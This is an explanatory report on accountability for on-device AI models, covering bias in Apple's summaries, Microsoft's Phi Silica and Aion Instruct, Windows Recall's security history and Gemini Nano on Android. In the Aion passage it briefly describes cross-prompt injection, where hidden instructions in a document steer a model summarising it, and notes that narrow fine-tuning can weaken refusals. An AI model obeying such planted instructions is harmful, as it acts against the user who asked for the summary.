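A larger experiment used more than 70,000 scenarios with two people in different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would have kept the pronoun ambiguous, but Apple's model assigned it to one of the two people in 77 percent of summaries. Of those assignments, 67 percent followed gender stereotypes, such as "she" for the nurse and "he" for the surgeon, compared with about half if the model had chosen at random. Assigning the pronoun to either person was a more basic fault than the stereotyping, because the text didn't support it.

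The researchers also wrote 900 ambiguous scenarios about characteristics such as age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. In one, a message mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and a positive test result that could have belonged to either. The summary attributed the result to the gay client. Apple's model invented such links in 15 percent of cases, and 72 percent of those links matched a stereotype. Google's Gemma3-1B, which is a third of the size, did so in 6 percent of cases, and 59 percent of those matched a stereotype. Apple's model therefore invented a stereotyped link in about 11 percent of scenarios and Google's in about 3.5 percent, so a small model need not make these errors as often as Apple's did.

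The percentages do not show how often real users see such summaries. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial gender biases if the query is vague* described the ambiguous pronouns as the study's biggest flaw, since real messages may rarely contain them. That criticism does not apply to the ethnicity test, where the stories stated the ethnicity. Testing through the developer framework also may not reproduce the effect of the special adapter Apple has described for its own summaries. The study predates the models in iOS 27.

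Neither The Decoder nor AppleInsider reported a reply from Apple. In its June 2026 account of the new models, Apple wrote that it works "to avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases", but it gave no measurement of bias that could be compared with the study's results.

### Remedies for publishers and the people described

The BBC had neither bought the summary feature nor supplied any part of it, so it had no buyer's rights. The EU's product liability rules would not help it either, because they compensate only natural persons. *Authors versus algorithms*, a post on the law firm blog MediaWrites, lists liability and intellectual property among the questions the false alerts raised. The BBC's reports on the affair describe complaints to Apple but mention no lawsuit.

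Someone misdescribed in a summary might sue for defamation, but most of the known errors would make weak cases. Calling Littler a champion does not damage his reputation. "Netanyahu arrested" suggests suspicion of a crime, but a court had already issued a warrant for him. In England, a claimant must also show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult when nobody knows how many phones displayed it. A court would also have to decide whether Apple "published" words that its software generated on a user's phone and no Apple employee saw. The usual time limit is one year, so a claim over the original alerts would now almost certainly be too late.

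In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Apple did not know about any particular sentence in advance, but after the BBC's complaint it knew that the feature made such errors, and a claimant could argue that leaving it on was reckless. In 2025, however, a court in Georgia rejected the radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because OpenAI had warned users about mistakes. Apple's new labels may therefore help its legal defence as well as protect readers.

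For a publisher, the better argument is that Apple's software put the publisher's name on text the publisher never wrote. Under the English law of passing off, the publisher would have to show that it has a reputation with the public, that the alert misled people about who was responsible for the text, and that this caused damage. It could make a similar claim over a registered trade mark, and a well-known mark has some protection against damage to its reputation even when nobody is confused. Apple could answer that the name correctly identified the app that sent the alerts. That answer is stronger when a line names Apple Intelligence than it was in December 2024, when only a small icon marked the text as a summary. The New York Times's 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft includes a related trade mark claim over false statements that chatbots attributed to the newspaper.

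People described in private messages have the least practical protection. In a test by AI Forensics, one summary labelled a pregnant job applicant unfit for work, although the original text did not. If a manager rejected a real applicant after reading such a summary, the applicant's clearest claim would be against the employer for discrimination. But the applicant would probably never learn that the summary existed.

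## Phi Silica on Windows PCs

Phi Silica, the language model that Microsoft supplies with Windows, has 3.8 billion weights. Both Windows' own features and outside apps use it. Microsoft has published far more about how app developers should use the model safely than about how Microsoft tested it. Microsoft is also about to replace it with Aion Instruct, which was due to start reaching PCs in the company's public test programme on 4 December 2026.

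### How apps reach the model

Microsoft put Phi Silica on Copilot+ PCs in 2024, beginning with machines that use Qualcomm's Snapdragon X chips, according to Microsoft's *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM* (2024). The model runs on the neural processing unit (NPU), an AI chip that uses less battery power than other processors would. A smaller helper model predicts the next few words, and Phi Silica checks them together, which is faster than producing one word at a time.

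Before an outside app can use Phi Silica, its developer must package it in a form Windows recognises and declare that it uses the system's AI models, according to Microsoft's troubleshooting advice. Some functions also require a token from Microsoft. The app then checks whether the model is ready, waits while Windows prepares it, and sends a prompt. Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica* gives the example of an app that requests the molecular formula of glucose and receives C6H12O6. Ready-made functions can also summarise a text, rewrite it or turn it into a table.

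The token gives Microsoft some control over which apps use the model, but Microsoft does not see the prompts those apps send. Microsoft's *Responsible AI and trustworthy innovation on Windows* (2025) says that developers can rewrite the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's text. Two apps on the same laptop may therefore get quite different behaviour from the same weights.

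In June 2026, Microsoft began testing Phi Silica on ordinary PCs, where it runs on the graphics chip. It requires an Nvidia GeForce RTX 30 series card or newer with at least 6 gigabytes of video memory, according to the release note quoted by TechSpot. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Tests Phi Silica for Windows AI on Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reported that only developers could try it at first, because it needed an experimental version of Windows and a developer mode. Microsoft has since described it as a preview.

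Microsoft states in its transparency note that output quality is the same on both kinds of PC because the weights are the same. That is plausible for short prompts, but quality may differ for long ones. Phi Silica accepts only about 3,500 tokens (pieces of words), or perhaps 2,600 English words. Copilot+ PCs can compress a prompt to fit more text, but PCs that use the graphics chip cannot. A summary of a long contract might therefore cover the final clauses on a Copilot+ PC but miss them on a PC that uses the graphics chip.

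The graphics chip is also slower at this work and has to share its time with games and video. Microsoft warns that people who wait longer for an answer may accept the first one without checking it.

### What the local filter blocks

The Windows filter gives each prompt and response a severity level in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. For each category, the app developer chooses the highest level to allow in prompts and the highest to allow in responses, which makes eight settings for text.

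Separate settings for prompts and responses are useful because a person may need to write something that the model should never write back. The developer of a diary app for teenagers might allow moderately severe text about self-harm in the prompt, so that a distressed user does not get an error message, but only the mildest such text in the response.

Microsoft's moderation documentation is inconsistent about whether the filter blocks severity level 3 content by default. It describes three settings. "Low" lets through content at levels 0 and 1, and "Medium", the default, lets through levels 0 to 3. It also says that "High" is not available because Windows blocks content at level 3 and above.

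The sample code beneath this explanation sets the limit for sexual content in prompts to "high", which is supposedly unavailable, and the limit for violence to "minimum", which the explanation doesn't mention. Perhaps "high" is unavailable only for responses, which would explain the sample code but not the overlap at level 3. Microsoft refers developers to Azure AI Content Safety, its cloud filter, for the meaning of the levels. Azure's scale for text runs from 0 to 7, so level 3 would be below the middle, and "high-risk" would be an odd name for it.

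Microsoft gives different accounts of the filter in two other documents, the platform card and the transparency note.

| Document | Default | What a developer can change | Fixed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform card | Blocks the highest severity level | Strictness in each category | High-risk content stays blocked at any setting |
| Transparency note | Filter "available and strongly recommended" | Thresholds; developers should "always enable" the filter in apps for users | None mentioned |
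| Moderation documentation | Filter on for every call, at "medium" | Thresholds for prompts and responses | Level 3 and above blocked, though "medium" includes level 3 |

Lowering a filter setting means opposite things in the platform card and the programming interface. In the card, developers can "lower the filter settings" for less sensitive uses, which apparently means loosening them. In the interface, a lower setting blocks more, because the number is a maximum. A developer who took the card literally would end up with a stricter filter than intended.

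Two of the three documents indicate that the filter is on by default and that the most severe content stays blocked whatever the developer chooses. The advice to "always enable" the filter suggests that a developer can switch it off, but none of the documents explains how. It is also unclear how severe content must be to be blocked at every setting. To find out, a developer would have to send the model texts of increasing severity and record where blocking begins.

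Suppose a homework app displays a violent passage to a child. The developer may say that it relied on Microsoft's default, and Microsoft can point to its advice to use stricter settings in apps for minors. But if the passage was at level 3, nobody could tell from the documentation whether the filter had failed or worked as designed.

If an app displays words as the model writes them, Windows checks the text more often, which slows the output slightly. Such an app may already have displayed the start of an answer when the filter stops the rest. If the app waits for the whole answer, Windows checks larger pieces.

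### What Microsoft has disclosed about its tests

Microsoft acknowledges in the platform card that Phi Silica has no "publicly released evaluation metrics". It gives only a general description of its checks, which cover whether the model writes coherent text, follows instructions and keeps to the expected format when it summarises or makes a table. For safety, Microsoft looks at how the model responds to sensitive or harmful material and whether the filter settings work as expected. It does not say how many prompts it used, who graded the answers, or how often the model or the filter failed.

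Microsoft's general accounts are more reassuring but no more specific. In its 2025 post on responsible AI, Microsoft describes reviews before launch, adversarial testing with standard benchmarks, and red teaming by groups of experts. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that Microsoft's review and red teaming before release included "every Phi model release", which probably covers Phi Silica. This is evidence that Microsoft reviewed and tested the model, but the statement doesn't include the results. Apple's single violation rate from 2024 has serious limits, but Microsoft has published no equivalent for Phi Silica.

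The tests may also be out of date. Microsoft has replaced the model on customers' PCs several times, and its support page summarizes the August 2026 update for Intel machines only as "a new release". Developers can learn from this that the model has changed, but not whether it now refuses more requests or makes different mistakes.

The extension to graphics chips has widened the gap. Microsoft describes performance checks only for Copilot+ PCs with NPUs. For other PCs, it asks developers to test on hardware like their customers', including cheaper machines. According to the transparency note, the filter should work the same way on both kinds of PC, but each developer has to find out what effects slower answers and shorter prompts have.

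### How adapters change the tested model

An adapter makes the model differ more from whatever Microsoft tested. In July 2025, Microsoft described how it had used an adapter itself to specialise Phi Silica for Learning Zone, its classroom app (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft controlled the model, the adapter and the app, so it would have been responsible for a bad quiz question under any view of accountability.

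Outside developers can do the same, but only through functions that Microsoft may change or withdraw at any time. Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* lists the prerequisites: a use that the ordinary model handles poorly, and criteria for a "good response". Each developer chooses those criteria, and the list does not include a safety test.

A law firm might train an adapter on its own letters so that the model writes in the firm's style. Because the letters are written with confidence, the adapted model may state an invented filing deadline just as confidently, and the Windows filter would not catch it. *Q-realign* found that narrow training can also weaken refusals.

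Microsoft writes in the platform card that an adapter "behaves predictably once loaded", but it has not published a test of Phi Silica's refusals with an adapter loaded. The developer is better placed to run such a test, because Microsoft cannot know what each adapter contains.

Adapters do make faults easier to investigate, because an adapter is a separate file and an investigator can run the same prompt with and without it on the same version of the model. If the error appears only with the adapter, the developer's training is the likely cause. The investigator needs the model version that was on the PC when the error occurred, which Windows may have since replaced.

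### The duties Microsoft passes on

Microsoft expects a lot of the companies that build on Phi Silica. Its platform card sets out tasks for "deployers", the organisations that put the model to use, and its transparency note sets out tasks for developers, which are often the same companies.

| What Microsoft asks for | What limits a developer who tries to do it |
|---|---|
| Tests of each use before release | Microsoft can replace the model after the test |
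| Red teaming | The result applies to one version of the model |
| Monitoring after release | The text stays on the device unless the app collects it |
| An incident plan with the ability to "disable or update the model" | Only Microsoft can update the model |
| A kill switch | A switch operated from a server needs a connection |
| A named person or team responsible for incidents | They can withdraw a feature but cannot correct the model |

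Much of this is reasonable. A developer whose app simplifies hospital letters knows that its users are patients and that a missing "not" could hurt them. Microsoft can't anticipate every such use, and the developer can collect a few hundred letters and check the results. The developer is also better placed to design the screen, choose the filter settings and decide whether the app should exist.

Microsoft's development guide recommends that outside testers red-team high-risk systems that use large language models, and that internal testers red-team "lower-risk, non-generative" systems. A recipe app that uses Phi Silica is low-risk but generative, so it fits neither description. Such an app would most likely come from a small developer, which is less likely than a large one to have a red team.

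Monitoring is harder to reconcile with the product's design. Microsoft asks developers to track how often the filter activates, have people review flagged content and watch for changes in behaviour after system updates. In the same transparency note, it advises them not to log prompts or responses without the user's informed consent. A developer who follows both pieces of advice will mostly have counts of filter activations. A jump in blocked responses after an update is a useful warning, but the counts do not show which sentences the filter blocked or include harmful answers it missed.

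The main weakness is apparent in the incident plan. If an update made Phi Silica more likely to drop negations in every app that uses it, each developer would have to discover the fault separately and could at most reword the prompt or turn off the feature. Only Microsoft controls the base model, so only it could correct the fault for everyone. But it gets no prompts from the devices and would have to learn of the fault from its own tests or from complaints. In the transparency note, Microsoft does not promise to correct a reported fault within a set time.

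This division of responsibility works for risks that come from a particular use, but not for faults in the model itself. Microsoft can repair those faults, but it has the least information from actual use and has assigned the monitoring to companies that cannot repair the model.

Microsoft also asks users to check what the model writes and avoid relying on it too much. If they use it for decisions about jobs, housing, health care or credit, Microsoft asks them to make sure that the people affected can understand and appeal the decision.

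Microsoft lists Phi Silica as a component that serves "Windows features and applications." When one of Windows' own features uses the model, Microsoft is also the app developer and has the app developer's duties. If that feature produces a bad summary, the PC maker is the only other company that might share responsibility.

### The change to Aion Instruct

*Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft developer blog, announced on 13 November that a new model would replace Phi Silica. Aion Instruct is smaller, with 2.3 billion weights, but accepts up to 32,000 tokens, about nine times as many as Phi Silica. Microsoft plans to bring it to the ordinary version of Windows in late January 2027, and to support AMD's RDNA 4 graphics chips as well as Nvidia's. In June, Microsoft (2026) offered developers an early version to test in its Edge browser.

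The switch shows in practice how Microsoft divides responsibility. "For most app developers, no action will be required," Al-Joundi writes. Their apps will start to receive text from a different model without any change to their code. Developers do have to act if they use their own adapters, highly customised prompts or software that parses the model's output. Al-Joundi also recommends checking the quality of apps that rely heavily on Phi Silica's particular behaviour.

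That advice is hard to reconcile with the platform card, in which Microsoft asks deployers to test their own uses before rollout. A developer who tested Phi Silica on hospital letters in the summer has no evidence about how Aion handles them, even though the programming interface has stayed the same. Developers will also have to retrain their adapters, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *微軟Windows本機AI將換新模型 參數減少近4成、輸入容量增至9倍* (2026).

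Microsoft has been more open about the new model than about the old one. It published Aion's weights on 19 November under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, and included a model card with test scores. Local Model Watch's *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (2026) reproduces the scores. Aion scored 83.9 on a test of following instructions and 74.9 on school arithmetic. It scored only 28.2 on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions where guessing would score about 25, so it is evidently better suited to rewriting a letter than to answering a medical question.

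None of the listed scores measures how often the model writes something harmful. In the card, Microsoft concedes that Aion may be vulnerable to deliberate attacks, and it names the three safety measures that most need improvement. One covers cross-prompt injection (XPIA), in which someone hides instructions in a document and the model follows them when a user asks for a summary. The longer input limit makes this more of a concern, since people will give the model whole reports and email threads that they have not read. Microsoft also warns that quality may vary between the eight languages the model supports, because only about 6 percent of the training data was in languages other than English.

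Microsoft released the weights at 16 bits each, but the version that will run on Windows PCs will be optimised for the device and paired with a separate moderation model. The scores therefore don't measure the compressed model or the complete system with its moderation model. Apple's 2024 safety figures had the same problem.

Open weights still improve accountability. Researchers can test the model with thousands of adversarial prompts and publish the failure rate without waiting for Microsoft, and developers can keep a fixed copy to compare with later versions. Attackers can also use the weights to find prompts that may work against the version on people's PCs.

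Microsoft has also added an invisible watermark to the text Aion generates, to meet some regions' rules on marking machine-written material. If the watermark survives copying and editing, it could help someone who complains about a passage prove that it came from the PC's own model. But most complainants have a screenshot, which would not contain the watermark.

### What is left for the PC maker

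Dell, HP and Lenovo sell Copilot+ PCs, but Microsoft gives them no part in the safety work. Microsoft wrote the platform card for deployers and end users and the transparency note for developers, and a company that only sells the PC under its own brand belongs to none of these groups. Such a company does not control the model's updates and cannot change the filter in someone else's app.

The PC maker's choices can still affect whether the model works. On PCs that run the model on the graphics chip, Microsoft requires the latest driver, the software that operates the chip, directly from the chip's manufacturer. It warns that the driver the PC maker installed may be inadequate and cause failures. An AI feature on a new laptop could therefore fail because the laptop's maker installed an old driver, and the owner might have to download a newer one from Nvidia's website to fix it.

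PC makers' standard warranties offer little help when a preinstalled model gives a bad answer. Dell's limited hardware warranty has long excluded software, including the operating system and anything Dell installed at the factory. Lenovo's has also excluded programs supplied with the machine, and HP has provided preinstalled software "as is" unless the software's licence or local law requires more. Under such a warranty, a buyer can claim for a failed screen but not for a false summary written by the PC. These warranties are voluntary, and a buyer's rights under consumer law are separate.

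PC makers take on a larger role when they add their own assistants, as Lenovo has done with AI Now and HP with AI Companion. The maker is then also the app developer, and its responsibilities depend on whose model the assistant runs. If the assistant calls Phi Silica, the maker has the same duties that Microsoft assigns to any other developer, and it is equally unable to repair the model. If the maker supplies a different model, it has chosen that model and can replace it, so it has no reason to forward complaints to Microsoft. It also has to provide its own filter, because the one in Windows checks only requests that go through Microsoft's programming interfaces.

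A PC maker's assistant may add another language model to those in Windows and the browser, with its own filter and updates. Support staff at Lenovo or HP would then have to find out which model wrote a disputed sentence before they could tell the customer whom to ask for a fix.

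## Windows Recall

Recall is a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots and makes them searchable. It runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which also have Phi Silica built in. Unlike a bad summary, which does harm by being wrong, Recall can do harm even when it works as intended, because it builds a detailed record of a person's life that a thief or a suspicious partner may want to read. Microsoft announced it in May 2024, postponed it after researchers found the record easy to steal, rebuilt it, and released it in April 2025.

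### How Recall records the screen

Once turned on, Recall saves a snapshot of the screen every few seconds. Software on the PC reads the text in each snapshot and stores it in an index, along with the time and the app that was open. Cunningham's *Windows Recall demands an extraordinary level of trust that Microsoft hasn’t earned*, an Ars Technica article from June 2024, reports that each snapshot from a fairly large screen was 500 to 600 kilobytes. A PC with a 256-gigabyte disk could keep about three months of use in a couple of dozen gigabytes. That is roughly 45,000 snapshots, or 500 a day.

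A second index lets the user search by meaning. A model on the PC turns each picture and piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar things get similar numbers. If the user types "pie chart", Recall can find a chart even if neither word was on the screen. The vectors need as much protection as the pictures, because someone who obtains them may be able to work out what the pictures contained.

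All of this happens offline, and Microsoft says it doesn't receive the snapshots or train models on them. At first, that was its main answer to critics.

### The first version, May and June 2024

On 20 May 2024, Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* presented Recall as a kind of photographic memory. Microsoft planned a preview for 18 June on its own Surface computers and on laptops from Acer, Asus, Dell, HP, Lenovo and Samsung. Few people outside the company, if any, had tested Recall. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2024), Microsoft had wanted a surprise for launch day.

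Within two days, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked Microsoft about its safeguards, as did its Irish counterpart, Microsoft's main privacy regulator in the EU (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft argued that a hacker would have to get hold of the device, unlock it and sign in before seeing any snapshots, according to the BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots*.

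The security researcher Kevin Beaumont soon showed that this was wrong. Recall kept the extracted text in an ordinary database, protected only by whole-disk encryption. That protects a laptop stolen while switched off, but once the owner has signed in, Windows decrypts files for the programs that ask for them, including malware that arrived over the internet. Beaumont tried this with a common data-stealing program on a test PC. According to the account quoted by Willison (2024), in *1st June 2024*, Microsoft's own security software detected the program, but the Recall data was gone before the software finished responding. Several days of text came to only about 90 kilobytes, so copying it took almost no time.

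Cunningham repeated part of this work and confirmed that the data was easy to find and read. Cunningham could open another user's snapshots from a second administrator account on the same PC after clicking through one warning. Recall could also keep messages that the user had deleted and pages viewed in some browsers' private windows.

Neither of them had a PC that officially supported Recall, because none was on sale yet. They could test it only because an independent developer known as Albacore had published a tool that enabled it in a preview of Windows. Without that tool, the fault might have reached customers on 18 June.

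Microsoft gave way in two stages, both recorded in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). On 7 June it made Recall opt-in, required users to sign in with Windows Hello (the Windows system for recognising a face, fingerprint or PIN), and promised to encrypt the index. On 13 June it postponed the general preview and said members of its public test programme would get Recall first. The laptops went on sale five days later without Recall, their best-known feature. Their makers had been taking pre-orders for four weeks, but Microsoft had designed Recall, was responsible for its fault and decided to withdraw it.

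### The redesign

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (September 2024) describes a much stronger system. During setup, Windows asks whether to save snapshots, and saves none unless the user agrees. The user also has to register a face or fingerprint. Recall then checks the computer, including its disk encryption and whether it started up securely, and won't run if the computer fails. PC makers play a part because they build the hardware that has to pass these checks.

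Recall encrypts each snapshot with a separate key. A security chip in the PC protects the keys, and only code in an "enclave" can use them. An enclave is an area of memory that the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, closes off from everything else on the computer. Even an administrator's account cannot read this memory, so Cunningham's method of reaching another user's snapshots no longer works.

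To search, the user scans their face or fingerprint, or enters a PIN if the sensor fails. The enclave briefly decrypts the data required, runs the search and returns only the results. The permission expires after a while, and Recall limits how many requests a program can make, so that malware cannot quickly copy everything in the store.

Users can delete a single snapshot, all snapshots from a period of time, or everything from one app. They can also remove the whole feature, an option Microsoft did not offer at first. Microsoft said in *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024) that removal left the program files on the disk while the company tested the function. By the following April, it said only that temporary copies of some non-executable files might remain for a time.

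Microsoft tested this version of Recall far more thoroughly than the first. Its internal attack team spent months reviewing the design and trying to break in, and an outside security firm did its own review and break-in test. But Microsoft's announcement did not name the firm or include its findings, so customers don't know how Recall did in the tests.

Microsoft's *New experiences coming to Copilot+ PCs and Windows 11* (2024) gave October as the planned start of the preview, but it began on 22 November for PCs with Qualcomm chips and on 6 December for those with Intel and AMD chips. General release followed on 25 April 2025, according to Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025), with a gradual rollout over the next month and a later date for the European Economic Area. Microsoft still labelled the feature a preview, although it was now offering it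 to every owner of a suitable PC.

### What the filter missed

Encryption protects snapshots that Recall has already saved, while the sensitive-information filter is supposed to prevent it from saving certain snapshots at all. The filter runs on the PC, is on by default, and uses software from Purview, Microsoft's data protection product for businesses. In September 2024 Microsoft wrote that the filter "helps reduce" the storage of passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers. That November it wrote more firmly that Recall would not save a snapshot in which it detected such information, but Recall could still save a snapshot if the filter failed to detect the information in it.

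Avram Piltch, then a journalist at Tom's Hardware, tested Recall's filter for sensitive information in December 2024. Piltch typed a card number into Notepad beside the words "Capital One Visa", along with a username and password, and Recall saved the snapshot. It also saved a loan application open in Microsoft's Edge browser, with a name, a date of birth and a US social security number. Piltch then built a web page with a form that explicitly asked for a card number, and Recall saved that too. The filter did work on the payment pages of two real online shops. Most of the details were invented, but the results were the same with a real card number.

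This test covered only a handful of cases on a preview version, so it doesn't give a failure rate. It suggests that the filter relied more on recognising a checkout page than on recognising a card number. That is surprising, because card numbers are among the easiest secrets to detect. They have a known length and a last digit calculated from the others, whereas passwords have no fixed form. Piltch tested the released version for The Register in August 2025 and again found card details and passwords in the snapshots.

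Users can also exclude apps and websites themselves, but Microsoft warned early testers that Recall might still save an excluded site if Edge showed it in a split screen or side panel. A filter that looks for numbers is not meant to catch a message about an illness, an affair or a plan to leave a job, although its author may care far more about that message than about a bank card, which the bank can replace.

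### How app developers blocked it

Developers of private messaging apps had not chosen Recall, it did not call their code, and Microsoft gave them no setting to keep their windows out of it. In May 2025, the encrypted messenger Signal worked around this by marking its window as copy-protected, a Windows feature that video services use to stop people recording films. Any screenshot of Signal on Windows 11 now comes out blank, whether Recall or the user takes it.

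jlund (2025), in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, a post on Signal's blog, is open about the cost. Some screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor sight may stop working properly, and people often have good reasons to take a screenshot. Signal therefore lets users turn the protection off after a warning. Its complaint was that Microsoft already kept browsers' private windows out of Recall and could have offered messaging apps the same treatment.

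Brave, a browser company, used that exception two months later to make Windows treat every Brave tab as private, so Recall ignores them all while ordinary screenshots still work. AdGuard, which makes ad-blocking software, added a setting that turns Recall off for the whole PC. All three companies were doing safety work on a feature that wasn't theirs, and each could protect only its own users.

### The dispute of 2026

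The redesign fixed the flaw Beaumont had found. In March 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hagenah, who had written a tool that extracted data from the first version, reported a different one to Microsoft. "The vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early," he said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*. The enclave protects stored snapshots, but Windows displays them in an ordinary program outside it. Hagenah showed that malware running under the owner's login, without administrator rights, could collect the data there.

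According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, Microsoft opened a case nine days after the report and concluded that this was not a vulnerability, because Recall was behaving as documented. Microsoft is right on this narrow point. It stated in its 2024 description that the part of Recall that displays results runs outside the enclave and is untrusted. Windows has also never done much to protect users from programs running under their own login, so malware running that way can already read documents and record keystrokes.

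But according to the same 2024 description, the time limit on each sign-in restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with the user, which is more or less what Hagenah did. Malware can normally get the files on a PC and whatever the owner does from then on, but with Recall it may also get months of past activity, including things the owner never chose to keep. Still, the attacker now has to run a program on the PC and wait for the owner to unlock Recall, which is harder than copying a file.

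A company normally fixes a vulnerability and tells customers about it. If Microsoft instead classifies the behaviour as part of the design, it has no fault to fix, and the remaining risk stays with PC owners, who are unlikely to know about enclaves.

Signal's post had warned that software is not secure merely because it runs on the user's own computer. Chung and Badhe (2026) write in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that local processing "answers only where computation occurs". Keeping the snapshots on the PC rules out a theft from Microsoft's servers, which could expose millions of people at once, but it does little to stop a thief who already has access to the PC. Without a central log, Microsoft also cannot notice a theft or warn the people affected.

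### People on someone else's screen

The owner of a PC can choose whether to use Recall, but the people who write to that owner can't. Suppose Anna, who has an iPhone and has never used Recall, emails a friend about a medical diagnosis. The friend reads the email on a Windows laptop with Recall on. Recall saves a snapshot of it, and Anna gets no notice and has no setting to change. Even if the friend deletes the email at Anna's request, the snapshot can remain.

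Recall takes pictures of disappearing messages, video calls and shared documents without the user deciding to capture each one. Microsoft could answer that people have always been able to keep or photograph what others send them. That answer is fairly good for ordinary email, which would be in the recipient's inbox anyway. It is much weaker for messages, calls and documents that would otherwise leave no copy, because someone previously had to decide to photograph them.

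| Protection | Who controls it | What it does for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The friend | Nothing, once the friend agrees |
| Encryption and sign-in | Microsoft | Makes theft harder; anyone who knows the friend's PIN may still get in |
| Sensitive-information filter | Microsoft | May catch a card number but not a diagnosis |
| Excluding the email app or site | The friend | Works if the friend thinks of it |
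| A block like Signal's | The app developer, though the friend can turn it off | Works only in apps that have one |

Data protection law helps less than Anna might expect. *A total Recall for data protection*, an article by the law firm Shoosmiths, summarises the UK and EU rules as applying only to processing for work. More exactly, the rules exempt what people do for purely personal or household purposes, which would cover the friend's use of the laptop. The exemption does not extend to a company that supplies the means of processing, but the main duties fall on whoever decides why and how to use the data, and Microsoft can argue that it never touches Anna's email.

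At work, by contrast, employers do have duties towards the clients and patients whose details appear on their screens. Microsoft removes Recall by default from PCs that an organisation manages. If the organisation allows Recall, each employee must still opt in, and only that employee can open the snapshots. This protects staff from prying managers, but it also means that an employer who receives a client's request for a copy of their data would have to ask each employee to search. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall* reports that the University of Pennsylvania urged its administrators to disable Recall altogether, citing unacceptable security, legal and privacy problems.

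The ICO never publicly blocked Recall. *Microsoft re-launches 'privacy nightmare' AI screenshot tool* reported that in autumn 2024 the ICO said Microsoft had told it of a "series of changes" and that the regulator would keep assessing the product before launch. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) credits the regulator's engagement for changes to generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. For Recall, it is hard to separate the regulator's influence from the researchers', because Microsoft announced the opt-in less than three weeks after the ICO's first questions and about a week after Beaumont's findings, which had caused a public outcry.

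Microsoft may be moving towards a design that saves less. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft was testing Project Pantheon, an app that saves only what the user selects and makes it searchable. An app like that would capture far less of other people's correspondence by accident, though Anna's friend could still choose to save her email.

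## Gemini Nano on other makers' phones and in Chrome

Google's Gemini Nano runs on phones from Samsung and many other makers, and in the Chrome browser on PCs of every brand. In both cases Google supplies and updates the model, although another company built the device. Samsung complicates accountability further by selling its own models, Google's and other companies' under one name, Galaxy AI.

### How the model reaches a Samsung phone

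AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, works on phones with Android 14 or later and a suitable processor. Google's features use it to detect scam messages, transcribe speech and suggest replies, according to 9to5Google's *Google explains why Android AICore occasionally takes up more storage*. Google's keyboard supplies the suggested replies, so they also appear in WhatsApp, even though WhatsApp's developer has not called the model and cannot correct a bad suggestion.

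Google lists supported devices from 17 brands besides its own, including laptops called Googlebooks from Acer, Asus, Dell, HP and Lenovo. Among Samsung's phones, the Galaxy Z Fold7 has the second generation of Gemini Nano, the Galaxy S26 the third and the Galaxy Z Fold8 the fourth. As with iPhones, two owners may so get different answers from the same app. The app can look up which version a phone has, but this would help someone investigating a complaint months later only if the app saved the result.

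AICore has no direct internet access, so it downloads models through a separate program, Private Compute Services, whose code is public. Google also restricts which programs can connect to AICore, and the list of permitted programs changes only with a full Android update. Samsung sends out those updates for its own phones, so it has some role in the software around the model but not in the model itself.

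When a new version of Gemini Nano arrives, AICore keeps the old one for up to three days so that the phone can switch back if the update fails. This helps when the new model crashes. But a model that starts dropping the word "not" from summaries would probably run without any error, and three days is not long for users to notice the problem and for Google to hear about it. After that, Google would have to send another download of several gigabytes.

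### A request's path through AICore

Suppose someone taps a button to proofread a message in a chat app on a Galaxy S26. The app passes the text to AICore through ML Kit, Google's toolkit for app developers. AICore refuses the request if the app is not open on screen or has used up its quota. Otherwise, a safety filter checks the text, AICore combines the base model with an adapter for proofreading, and the model writes a corrected version. A filter then checks that version before the app receives it.

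*An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, by Google engineers Zhang and Couque (2024), describes three safeguards along this path, all of which work offline. They are, in order, the model's safety training, the safety training of the adapters, and the pair of filters. Google trains the adapters for particular tasks and includes safety examples suited to each. Since Google trains both the model and these adapters, it is the company that can repair a fault in either.

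Zhang and Couque also write that the filters work "without any loss in quality", but they give no figures. Apple's developers have run into many false alarms from a similar filter, so the claim needs evidence.

Google has since allowed apps on some phones to send Gemini Nano their own prompts and have it carry out multi-step tasks by calling the apps' functions. If the model tries to move the wrong hospital appointment, for example, only the app's own checks could stop it. The Galaxy S25 supports the ready-made tasks, such as proofreading and summaries, but is not on Google's list of phones for these newer uses.

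Google is also working on protecting personal data from theft. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) announced a sealed area of memory for this data, somewhat like the one Microsoft built for Recall. A phone maker can keep its own database there, and Google plans to let AICore run models inside it later. An assistant could then summarise the owner's schedule without exposing the underlying messages to the rest of the phone, though the summary could still be wrong.

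### What Google has published about testing

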